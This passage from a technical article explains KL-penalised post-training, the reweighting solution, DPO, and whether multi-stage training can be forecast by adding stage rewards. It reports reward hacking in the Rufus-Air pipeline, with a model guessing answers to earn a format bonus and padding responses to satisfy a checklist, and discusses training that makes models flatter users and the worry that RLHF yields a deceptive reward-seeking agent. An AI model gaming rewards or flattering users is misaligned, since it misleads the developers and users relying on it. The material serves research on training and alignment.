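# KL anchoring to a reference model and the prediction of multi-stage training

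## Training stages, reference models and the KL penalty

In KL anchoring, a developer trains a large language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for departing from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL anchoring is the most common way to constrain reward training, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

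The technique also interests people who want to predict what training produces, because the penalised objective has an exact solution. In principle, they can use that solution to forecast the trained model from the starting model. But developers now train a model in many steps, called stages, each with its own data and objective and each starting from the previous stage's output. Whether forecasts for single stages can be combined into a forecast for the finished model is an open question.

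### Models as policies, and how developers train them

A language model reads a prompt x and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) × π(y_2|x, y_1) × … × π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π, as in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

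In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name, then went on to an executive order, a gambling statute and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

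Everything after pretraining goes by the name post-training, and four methods matter here.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but switches the text to selected examples of prompts with good responses. It teaches the question-and-answer format.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses and choosing the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to assign a numerical reward r(x, y) to any response y to a prompt x. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

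Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a reference model as the baseline for both.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final answer matches the correct one. It drives most of the recent progress in math and coding.

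SFT and standard DPO train on a fixed dataset, while RLHF and RLVR train on outputs sampled from the current policy. The model that starts an RLHF or RLVR stage therefore partly determines the data it will learn from.

### KL divergence

For one prompt, the KL divergence of a trained policy π from a reference model π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The quantity inside the sum, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is the log-ratio of a response. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the trained policy, so it is easy to estimate by sampling some responses, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree.

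Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A 90% and B 10%; after training, each has 50%. With natural logarithms,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a true distance. The asymmetry grows when the reference model gives a response very low probability. If π_ref gives B a probability of one in a thousand and π still gives it one in two, KL(π‖π_ref) rises to 2.76 but KL(π_ref‖π) rises only to 0.69. Reward training normally uses KL(π‖π_ref), which heavily penalizes a model for putting a lot of probability where the reference model put almost none.

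### The penalised objective

A KL-penalised stage looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over the stage's prompts and the policy's own responses. The number β is the penalty strength, the price in reward of one unit of KL divergence. In the two-response example, let B earn a reward of 1 and A nothing. Moving from 10% to 50% on B lifts the average reward by 0.4 and costs 0.51β. At β = 0.1 the move pays easily. At β = 1 it loses, and the policy does better by staying where it was. The break-even price is about 0.78.

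In classical reinforcement learning, the policy starts out random, so it has no abilities to preserve. A language model starts with most of its abilities, and the reward measures only a small part of them, so a KL penalty is used to keep the model close to its reference model. The reward is also imperfect, because training optimises a proxy reward that stands in for what the developer wanted. When researchers have a better measure to compare it with, they call that measure the gold reward. With enough optimisation, the proxy diverges from what the developer wanted. Lambert writes that this over-optimisation can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in wildly wrong answers. Researchers applied a KL penalty to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular, and it soon became a core technique for fine-tuning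 pretrained models.

The reference model is usually the SFT model, though it can be a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. The choice matters much more when training has eight stages than when it has one.

### A current pipeline: Rufus-Air

Companies rarely publish their full training recipes, but *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes one for an Amazon model. Training starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, and proceeds through eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint.

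| Stage | Source of the training signal | Score on one target benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | 9 million examples from 17 public datasets | no before-score (starts from the base model) |
| 2. Reasoning RL | Automatic checks of maths, science and puzzle answers | GPQA, science questions: 68.2 → 73.5 |
| 3. Coding RL | Tests run on the model's programs | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 → 75.9 |
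| 4. Instruction-following RL | Lists of conditions, checked by code or by another language model | IFBench: 63.8 → 77.8 |
| 5. General agent | State of a simulated service after the task | MCP-Atlas, tool use: 35.0 → 42.8 |
| 6. Coding agent | Tests run on the final state of a sandbox | SWE-bench Verified: 65.6 → 67.8 |
| 7. Search agent | Language model grading the final answer | BrowseComp: 34.2 → 37.2 |
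| 8. RLHF | Learned reward model | Arena-Hard creative writing: 38.6 → 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for this order. Basic skills come before the advanced ones that build on them, and rewards that are hard to cheat come before rewards that are easy to cheat, so the model spends less time under pressure to exploit a weak reward. The fourth stage seems to break the second rule, because it relies partly on a language model as judge but precedes two stages with hard automatic checks. They explain that following instructions is close to what the model already does by then, so it has little room to game the judge.

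Some experience supports the worry about cheating. In the search stage, an early version of the reward included a small bonus for putting the answer in the required box, and the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without searching. In the instruction stage, adding optional conditions to the checklist led the model to write long, padded responses to try to cover every possible item.

The order of the stages has less support. Chang and colleagues say that it worked and that earlier experiments and the compute budget shaped it, but they do not present it as optimal. They also warn that it does not protect gains from earlier stages, because every later stage updates the same parameters. The search stage uses a small KL penalty (β = 0.001), with the model from the start of that stage as the reference, and the reasoning stage uses no KL penalty.

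### Stage predictions and why they have to chain

Let π_0 be the pretrained model. In the notation of *ACLArena* (2026), a study of sequential post-training, stage k trains the policy π_(k−1) on a set of prompts D_k with a reward r_k to produce π_k. A stage prediction is a claim about how π_k will behave, based on π_(k−1) and the stage's data, reward and settings. For example, one might predict that coding RL will raise the share of contest problems solved without changing the tone of ordinary chat. A prediction closer to safety researchers' concerns is that a particular round of preference training will make the model flatter its users, even on subjects the data doesn't cover.

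Users interact only with the last model in the training sequence, such as π_8, and never with π_1. A perfect theory of what the first stage does to a model might still be little help in predicting the released one, because later stages could strengthen, mask or reverse the effect. For example, the coding-agent stage of Rufus-Air raised the SWE-bench score from 65.6 to 67.8, but the finished model is back at 65.6. The difference is eleven problems out of 500, so it may be noise. If the drop is real, we can't tell which of the two later stages caused it, because Chang and colleagues did not run the benchmark between them.

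A second difficulty is that predicting each stage requires knowing the model that enters it. A developer halfway through a pipeline can measure that model, but someone forecasting the whole pipeline in advance has only π_0 and must use a predicted π_1 to predict π_2, and so on. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, errors are independent and nothing later corrects them, an eight-stage forecast will be right 43% of the time. This calculation is crude, but it shows that a theory that predicts one stage well can still be poor at predicting eight.

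What a stage teaches also depends on the model it starts from. In most of its reinforcement learning stages, the Rufus-Air recipe discards prompts that the current policy already solves reliably, so different earlier training would have produced a different training set. Instruction-following RL gained more when it started from the reasoning checkpoint than straight from SFT. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states the general rule that stage A followed by stage B gives a different model from B followed by A.

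This matters in practice for alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* adds a stage of training on fictional scenarios in which AIs choose the aligned action, between pretraining and the reinforcement learning that builds capabilities. Earlier work had suggested that such documents help, but had not examined whether the benefit lasts through the reasoning training that frontier models then go through.

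### The hope for a theory, and the doubt

The larger hope is that a science of generalisation could show which goals a given course of training instils. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently in situations the data did not cover. Tests alone cannot rule that out, so they want a mathematical account of how data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure shapes behaviour. They start from a result in Bayesian statistics that a simple, slightly wrong solution can be favoured over a complex, accurate one when data is limited, with the preference reversing as data accumulates. If the simple solution is the misaligned one, it would be useful to know that before training begins. The forum post *Understanding and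 Controlling LLM Generalization* expresses a more practical hope that a mature science might let developers predispose models towards alignment.

The best argument in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is that researchers can record every weight and every update during training, whereas researchers in most sciences can't observe their subject so completely.

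Even the optimists give reasons for doubt. Simon and colleagues expect that extending theory from today's solvable cases to large language models will be "a heavy lift". They place their theory at the level of physics, the farthest from the "psychology" that covers questions about a model's goals. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of understanding safety requires may prove intractable. They also see reinforcement learning as a problem because the model's actions shape the data.

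The doubt is greater when training has several stages. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, write that the interactions between stages "remain poorly understood". Experiments on these interactions are expensive, and theory is easiest when each stage is trained until it stops improving, which developers rarely do.

Yet the same paper solves a very small three-stage pipeline. In pretraining, a linear network learns which directions in the data carry signal. SFT then trains a simple classifier on top, correcting it at every step with partly noisy labels. In the last stage, the classifier makes T decisions in a row and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is P^T. With T = 6, that is about 5% at P = 0.6 and 53% at P = 0.9, so starting from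 an SFT model skips most of the long plateau at the start of reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues found the same effect in OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems.

That result is evidence against the strongest form of the doubt, that stacking stages makes prediction impossible in principle. It gives much less support to the hope about goals, because the toy model freezes what pretraining learned and predicts accuracy on a task with known right answers.

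Another approach, suggested by the KL penalty, is to ignore the path that training takes and work out where a stage would end up if it optimised its objective completely. For any model and any reward, the result is exactly the reference model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. When each stage uses the previous stage's output as its reference model, as the search stage of Rufus-Air does, the result for one stage is the starting point for the next.

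## One training stage as a reweighting of the reference model

For a single prompt x, the penalised objective is a sum over all possible responses:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

To solve it, turn the reward into a logarithm too. Since r = β log exp(r/β), both terms fit inside one log:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but it usually doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z:

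Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and substituting it into the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can't change the first term. The second term is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The policy given by the reweighting formula, π*, is therefore the unique optimum, and its objective value is β log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation and traces the result to earlier work on reinforcement learning. The result assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a network with a fixed number of weights can't quite do, and it applies only to the prompts in the stage's data.

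The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while the KL divergence in the last line measures how far the policy still is from the target.

### Z and the strength of the penalty

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own responses. Taking logs of the formula shows what it does:

log-ratio of y = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

A response gains probability only if its reward is above β log Z. A decent response can therefore lose probability if the reference model already produces many better ones. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, derives the same result another way, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero and using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one.

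Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. But Z cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The odds of the first response against the second after training are the odds before training multiplied by exp((r_1 − r_2)/β).

Take the earlier example, in which the reference model gives response A 90% and B 10%, and only B earns a reward, of 1.

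| β | Multiplier on B's odds | B's probability at the optimum | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

At β = 1, moving B to 50% was worse than leaving it unchanged. The table shows that a smaller move, to 23%, is better than either.

As β grows without limit, every multiplier approaches 1 and the optimum approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the highest-reward responses. If several tie, it is split among them in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. When β is exactly zero, any split among them is optimal.

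Reweighting can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a trillion and is the only one to earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises its probability to about one in 45 million, and reaching 50% would require a β of about 0.036. So even at the optimum, what a stage can achieve depends heavily on what the reference model could already do.

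### The reward as evidence

The reweighting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is a prior times a likelihood, divided by a constant. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the best way to understand the purpose of the KL penalty.

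The reweighting can be read as conditioning on an event O, "this text is acceptable", whose probability given the text is exp(r). The reward must then be zero or negative, because it is the log of a probability. Suppose a model gives polite replies 80% of the time and rude ones 20%, and a classifier gives polite replies a 0.9 chance of being acceptable and rude ones 0.3. With the log of that chance as the reward and β = 1, the optimum is exactly the model's distribution conditioned on acceptability, and the share of rude replies falls to 7.7%. Halving β squares the likelihoods, as if the same evidence had been observed twice, and the share falls to 2.7%.

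Training then becomes approximate inference. The network usually cannot represent the posterior π* exactly, so training minimises KL(π‖π*) over the distributions the network can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference, and the penalised objective is the standard lower bound they maximise.

Without the KL penalty, maximising reward puts all probability on the single best response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite reports of it in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where text becomes less fluent and more repetitive. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They also point out that some methods match a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning, and that these work about as well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises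 reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), develops the point and shows that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching.

On this account, a stage can go wrong because developers choose a bad target or because training fails to reach a good one. It also means that training isn't the only way to reach the target. Filtering, a crude alternative, samples responses from the reference model and discards unacceptable ones. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents a more refined method for models whose weights the user can't access. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small trained network to estimate how promising each one is, and repeatedly drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. As the number of attempts grows, the weighted collection approaches π*. In three simulated environments (online shopping,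 science experiments and crafting), the method beat prompting and, with enough computation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But the experiments kept only the best attempt from each run, so they are better evidence of the method's usefulness than of the shape of π*.

### Is staying close a principle or a hack?

Some alignment researchers rejected the claim that the penalty has a deep justification. They argued that the best action is usually not random, so a model should often converge on the single output that looks best given its beliefs. If users want ten different drafts, developers should reward variety directly, since closeness to web text is an odd way to get it. On this view, the penalty is useful in practice because it keeps the model exploring and slows changes to the policy enough for the reward model to remain accurate. Other ways of limiting change would then work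 just as well.

Others replied that this assumes good feedback will eventually be available even for goals as hard to check as telling the truth. If it isn't, staying close to existing data is an important defence against exploiting bad feedback. And if you want a good predictor of the world, staying close to one is principled, because training then only selects which conditional prediction the model gives.

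Korbak responded that the disagreement depends on what the model is for. A decision-maker may need its original distribution only as scaffolding, but for an oracle that answers from human knowledge, staying close to that knowledge may be valuable in itself. Both sides accept the same formula, so they can't settle the disagreement mathematically.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, base a safety proposal on the predictor view. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world and hope to get useful work from it by conditioning it on safe circumstances, such as a careful human researcher writing the answer. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that RLHF produces such a predictor, with a condition built in, rather than an agent that pursues reward and may deceive. They write that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the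 hypothesis true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice.

They also suggest that, because rewards act as log-probabilities, developers could ask people how likely an output is to have some property and use the log of the answer as the reward. If that isn't possible, a bounded reward at least limits the update. With rewards between 0 and 1, the update can change the odds between any two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/β).

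Hubinger and colleagues call the result only suggestive of what happens in practice. They point to mode collapse, in which a model finds one successful way of responding and stops trying others that may be equally good. This could not happen if the formula held, so training may depart from the formula in other ways too.

Better convergence also wouldn't show how the network computes its outputs, which was the concern of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. A network that matched π* perfectly on every training prompt could be either a conditioned predictor or an agent that happens to produce the same text on those prompts.

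### From the formula to DPO

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model and then search for π*. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula can run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term looks fatal, because Z is incomputable. But preference data involve only comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in RLHF, the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z and it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it is

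loss = −log σ( β [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l] )

The updates are largest where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

The policy's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio. It equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant, say 5, to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all rewards that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every response some probability. DPO therefore loses no generality by writing rewards this way.

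If people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry odds are 4 to 1, and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by 4^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, that factor is about a million, so training to the optimum on even a fairly mild preference nearly eliminates the less preferred response.

### What the DPO loss leaves free

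RLHF and DPO have the same optimum on paper, but the DPO loss on a finite dataset contains much less information than the full objective. It depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, and only for the pairs in the data. Consider two policies trained from the same reference model:

| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Rejected | 30% | 10% | 1% |
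| Everything else | 40% | 40% | 94% |

Both policies make the preferred response five times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. Yet 94% of the time, policy 2 gives some other response, which no one compared with anything. If comparisons linked every possible response to every other, directly or through a chain, the differences would determine the whole policy, but preference datasets typically have one pair per prompt.

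The penalty can also fail when a pair appears only once, because a single label can't show that the preference is only 80–20. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, and β affects only how fast it falls. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability approaches zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability.

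This happens in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probability of both responses towards zero. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw a milder form when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. The implicit reward of both responses fell while the gap between them widened.

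Rafailov and Hejna's team argue that the theory predicts some decline in the implicit reward of the preferred responses. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so this is roughly an average over those responses. When the team skipped that fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

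A falling probability for preferred responses is therefore weak evidence against the formula. Where the lost probability goes is more informative. The data don't determine this, so it depends on the network and its starting point. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a "squeezing effect" that earlier researchers derived for a simple linear model, in which lowering the probability of a rejected response mostly raises the probability of responses that were already likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) observed a similar effect. During DPO, the probability of the preferred responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell, as intended, but the probability of a third response that the model already favoured after SFT also rose.

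*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured how updates affected four kinds of response to 64 prompts. A single update on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, and barely changed that of unrelated ones. With many pairs, updates from one pair interfered with related responses in others, which may be one reason preferred responses lose probability.

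*Unintentional Unalignment* found that the shift can be catastrophic even for prompts with many acceptable answers, including in safety training. Predicting the result of a DPO stage therefore requires knowing how the network spreads an update to responses outside the data, as well as the preference data and β.

### Every change is a reweighting

The most serious objection to using the formula as a theory is that it fits everything. Take any reference model and any other policy π with the same support, meaning that both give nonzero probability to the same responses. Now define

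r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Then Z is the sum of π over all responses, which is 1, and the optimum is exactly π. Every such policy is therefore the optimum of some KL-penalised problem. Since language models give almost every sequence some probability, this holds for the result of nearly any change to a model. For example, a model damaged by adding random noise to its weights is exactly optimal for some reward, although nobody wrote that reward down or trained on it.

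Researchers who use the formula know this and rely on it. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) write that any fine-tuned model can be viewed this way, however it was made. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) states this as a theorem and applies it to both SFT and DPO. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove a token-by-token version but caution that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

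So saying that a stage reweighted its reference model rules out almost nothing. Even β can't be determined afterward, because doubling both β and the reward gives the same policy. Comparing the trained model with its reference reveals only the ratio r/β. It is also circular to infer an implicit reward from a trained model and then use that reward to explain the model.

The formula can predict a stage's outcome only when r and β are known independently of that outcome. Both are known for RLHF with a KL penalty, because the reward model exists before the stage begins and β is set in the configuration file. The same holds for a stage that rewards passing tests and has a penalty, such as the search stage of Rufus-Air. For DPO, β is known but the reward is implicit, so a forecaster would have to estimate it separately from the preference data. SFT has neither a stated reward nor a β, so the formula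 can describe its outcome as a reweighting but can't predict it.

### What a known reward rules out

With r and β fixed in advance, the formula requires the log-ratios of responses to one prompt, plotted against their rewards, to fall on a straight line with slope 1/β. Two responses with equal rewards must therefore keep their relative odds. Suppose a model solves a maths problem with algebra twice as often as with geometry, and the reward depends only on the final answer. After the stage, correct algebraic solutions should still be twice as common as correct geometric ones. If the geometric solutions have disappeared, training did not reach the optimum.

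A near miss is informative too, because the derivation gives the distance from the target exactly:

KL(π ‖ π*) = (β log Z − J(π)) / β

If a policy's objective is 0.05 below the maximum at β = 0.1, its divergence from π* is 0.5. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall corresponds to a divergence of 50, so a policy can score close to the maximum and still be far from π*. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves a related result, that any method achieving a comparable trade-off between reward and KL divergence must end up close to the same optimum, even if it doesn't use this objective.

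The reweighting formula can also account for a pattern that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained by their Bayesian view. In earlier RLHF experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the formula gives a reward gain of s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain equals s√(2 KL). This match depends on the extra assumption that training passes near the optimum for one value of β after another.

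Mitchell and colleagues tested this differently, by taking the reward from one model and applying it to another. They computed the log-ratio between a small chat model and its base model, then used it to reweight a much larger base model. For example, they applied the changes from fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to the 70-billion-parameter base model. Across three model families and two sets of questions, this recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large one. The prediction could have failed, so this is evidence that log-ratios carry over between models, but it is limited because GPT-4 graded the answers for overall qualities and the experiment did not compare the full distributions.

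For a behaviour that matters, a forecaster doesn't need the probability of every response. They can sample from the reference model before the stage, label each response as showing the behaviour or not, and score it with the reward. The formula then gives

odds after = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) with the behaviour) / (average of exp(r/β) without it)

Suppose the model flatters its users in 20% of responses, and the reward model scores every flattering response 0.3 higher than every non-flattering one. The predicted share of flattering responses is 40% at β = 0.3 and 83% at β = 0.1. The estimate gets less reliable as β falls, because a few high-reward responses dominate the averages and the sample may miss the rare responses that would carry the most weight.

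## Chaining stages by adding their rewards

Suppose a developer runs two KL-penalised stages in a row and uses the output of the first as the reference model for the second. If both stages reach their optimum, the reweighting formula applies twice:

π_1(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(r_1(x, y)/β_1)

π_2(y|x) ∝ π_1(y|x) exp(r_2(x, y)/β_2)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". It leaves out Z, which is the same for every response to a given prompt. Substituting the first line into the second gives

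π_2(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(r_1(x, y)/β_1 + r_2(x, y)/β_2)

Each further stage multiplies by one more exponential, so after n stages

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp( Σ_i r_i(x, y)/β_i )

In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) derive this chaining rule by induction for models that answer questions about pictures. They train in three DPO stages, on easy, medium and hard preference pairs, and make the current model the new reference after each stage. Their version uses the same β throughout. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a version in which β changes from round to round but the reward stays the same.

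The chaining rule lets us forecast a whole pipeline from π_0 and each stage's reward and penalty strength, without the models in between. The final model is the optimum of a single imaginary stage that starts from π_0, with reward Σ r_i/β_i and penalty strength 1. The sampling estimate for one stage therefore works for the whole pipeline, provided we score each response from π_0 with every stage's reward. But the estimate gets less reliable as stages accumulate, because the exponents grow.

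For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

log-odds after n stages = log-odds under π_0 + Σ_i [r_i(x, y_1) − r_i(x, y_2)]/β_i

Each stage adds an amount to the log-odds that depends on the stage's reward and β, but not on the model the stage starts from. Running k stages with the same reward and β is therefore equivalent to running one stage at β/k, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

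### Three responses and two stages

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is a correct answer, B is a wrong answer, and C is a wrong answer that flatters the user. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01.

Stage 1 checks correctness, with β = 1, and gives A a reward of 1 and B and C a reward of 0. Stage 2 uses a reward model that overrates flattery, with β = 0.5, and gives A a reward of 1, B 0 and C 2.

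| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| Stage 1 multiplier | e ≈ 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| After stage 1 | 0.731 | 0.264 | 0.005 |
| Stage 2 multiplier | e² ≈ 7.4 | 1 | e⁴ ≈ 54.6 |
| After stage 2 | 0.906 | 0.044 | 0.049 |

Stage 1 changes only A's weight, but dividing by the new total lowers the probabilities of B and C, and C's falls to about half its original value. Stage 2 then raises C's probability about ninefold. Although C earned twice A's reward in stage 2, A is still 18 times as likely as C at the end. That ratio was 50 in the base model and 136 after stage 1.

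If the order is reversed, the stage with the flattery-prone reward model comes first and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.781, 0.104 and 0.115, so C has 11.5% halfway through instead of 0.5%. The correctness stage then multiplies A's weight by e, and the result is again 0.906, 0.044 and 0.049, because the exponents total 3 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C in either order.

### Order and persistence

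Since the order of addition doesn't affect the total, the rule implies that reordering a fixed set of stages can't change the final model. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this for preference training on several data sources, one after another. The proof assumes that each stage reaches the exact optimum for unlimited data from its source. Under that assumption, training on a source shifts the relative log-probability of any two responses by an amount that depends only on that source. Real stages don't behave this simply. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* found that checkpoints with matched accuracy could respond very differently to the same later reinforcement learning.

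The rule also implies that the effects of early stages persist. The first of eight stages counts as much as the last if their reward gaps and β are the same. In the example, stage 1 multiplied the odds of A over C by e. A later stage that rewards A and C equally leaves that factor in place, and only a stage that rewards C more than A can cancel it.

An earlier stage's reward term can persist without showing in behaviour, because later terms can outweigh it. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.5, its score on counting questions rose from 83.4 to 84.2 in the easy stage but had fallen to 77.0 by the end of the hard stage. Over the same stages, its score on relations between objects fell from 69.1 to 59.9 and then rose to 76.4. We can't tell from these scores whether later terms outweighed earlier ones or the stages failed to reach their optimum.

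*SPO* (2024) also trains on one kind of preference after another, but it is designed to protect earlier gains directly. The optimum for each round depends on both the previous model and the rewards from earlier rounds, so an early reward is added to the sum again in addition to its effect through the previous model.

### An identity and a prediction

Part of the chaining rule is true of any sequence of models, however developers trained them. For two stages,

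log(π_2/π_0) = log(π_1/π_0) + log(π_2/π_1)

because π_1 cancels. As with a single stage, the rule becomes a prediction only when someone knows r_i/β_i before the stage runs and uses it in place of the stage's log-ratio.

Li and colleagues' derivation doesn't meet that standard, because they don't compute r_t, the reward for stage t, in advance and compare it with the trained model. They combine several losses and let r_t absorb all their weights, which makes it an implicit reward. Their falling hallucination rates show that the training works, but are only weak evidence that the rewards added up.

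The identity is still useful for measurement. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes a sequence of DPO stages on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different preference objective. Each stage trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and uses the model from the start of that stage as its reference. For evaluation, the researchers compare every checkpoint with the original model, which puts the implicit rewards from all stages on one scale. This measures the running total of the stages' log-ratios, whether or not any stage reached its optimum.

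### The five premises

The chaining rule predicts a trained model only under these conditions:

1. **Each stage reaches its optimum.** A stage that stops early, or a network that can't represent the target distribution, produces a different model, and the next stage starts from that one.
2. **Each stage's reference model is the previous stage's output, held fixed.** The DPO stages in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* work this way. If the reference changes partway through a stage, or stays at some older model, the sum has different terms.
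3. **Each stage's reward is a fixed function that the forecaster knows beforehand.** This fails if developers collect new comparisons from the current model and fit a new reward model to them, because r_2 then depends on π_1.
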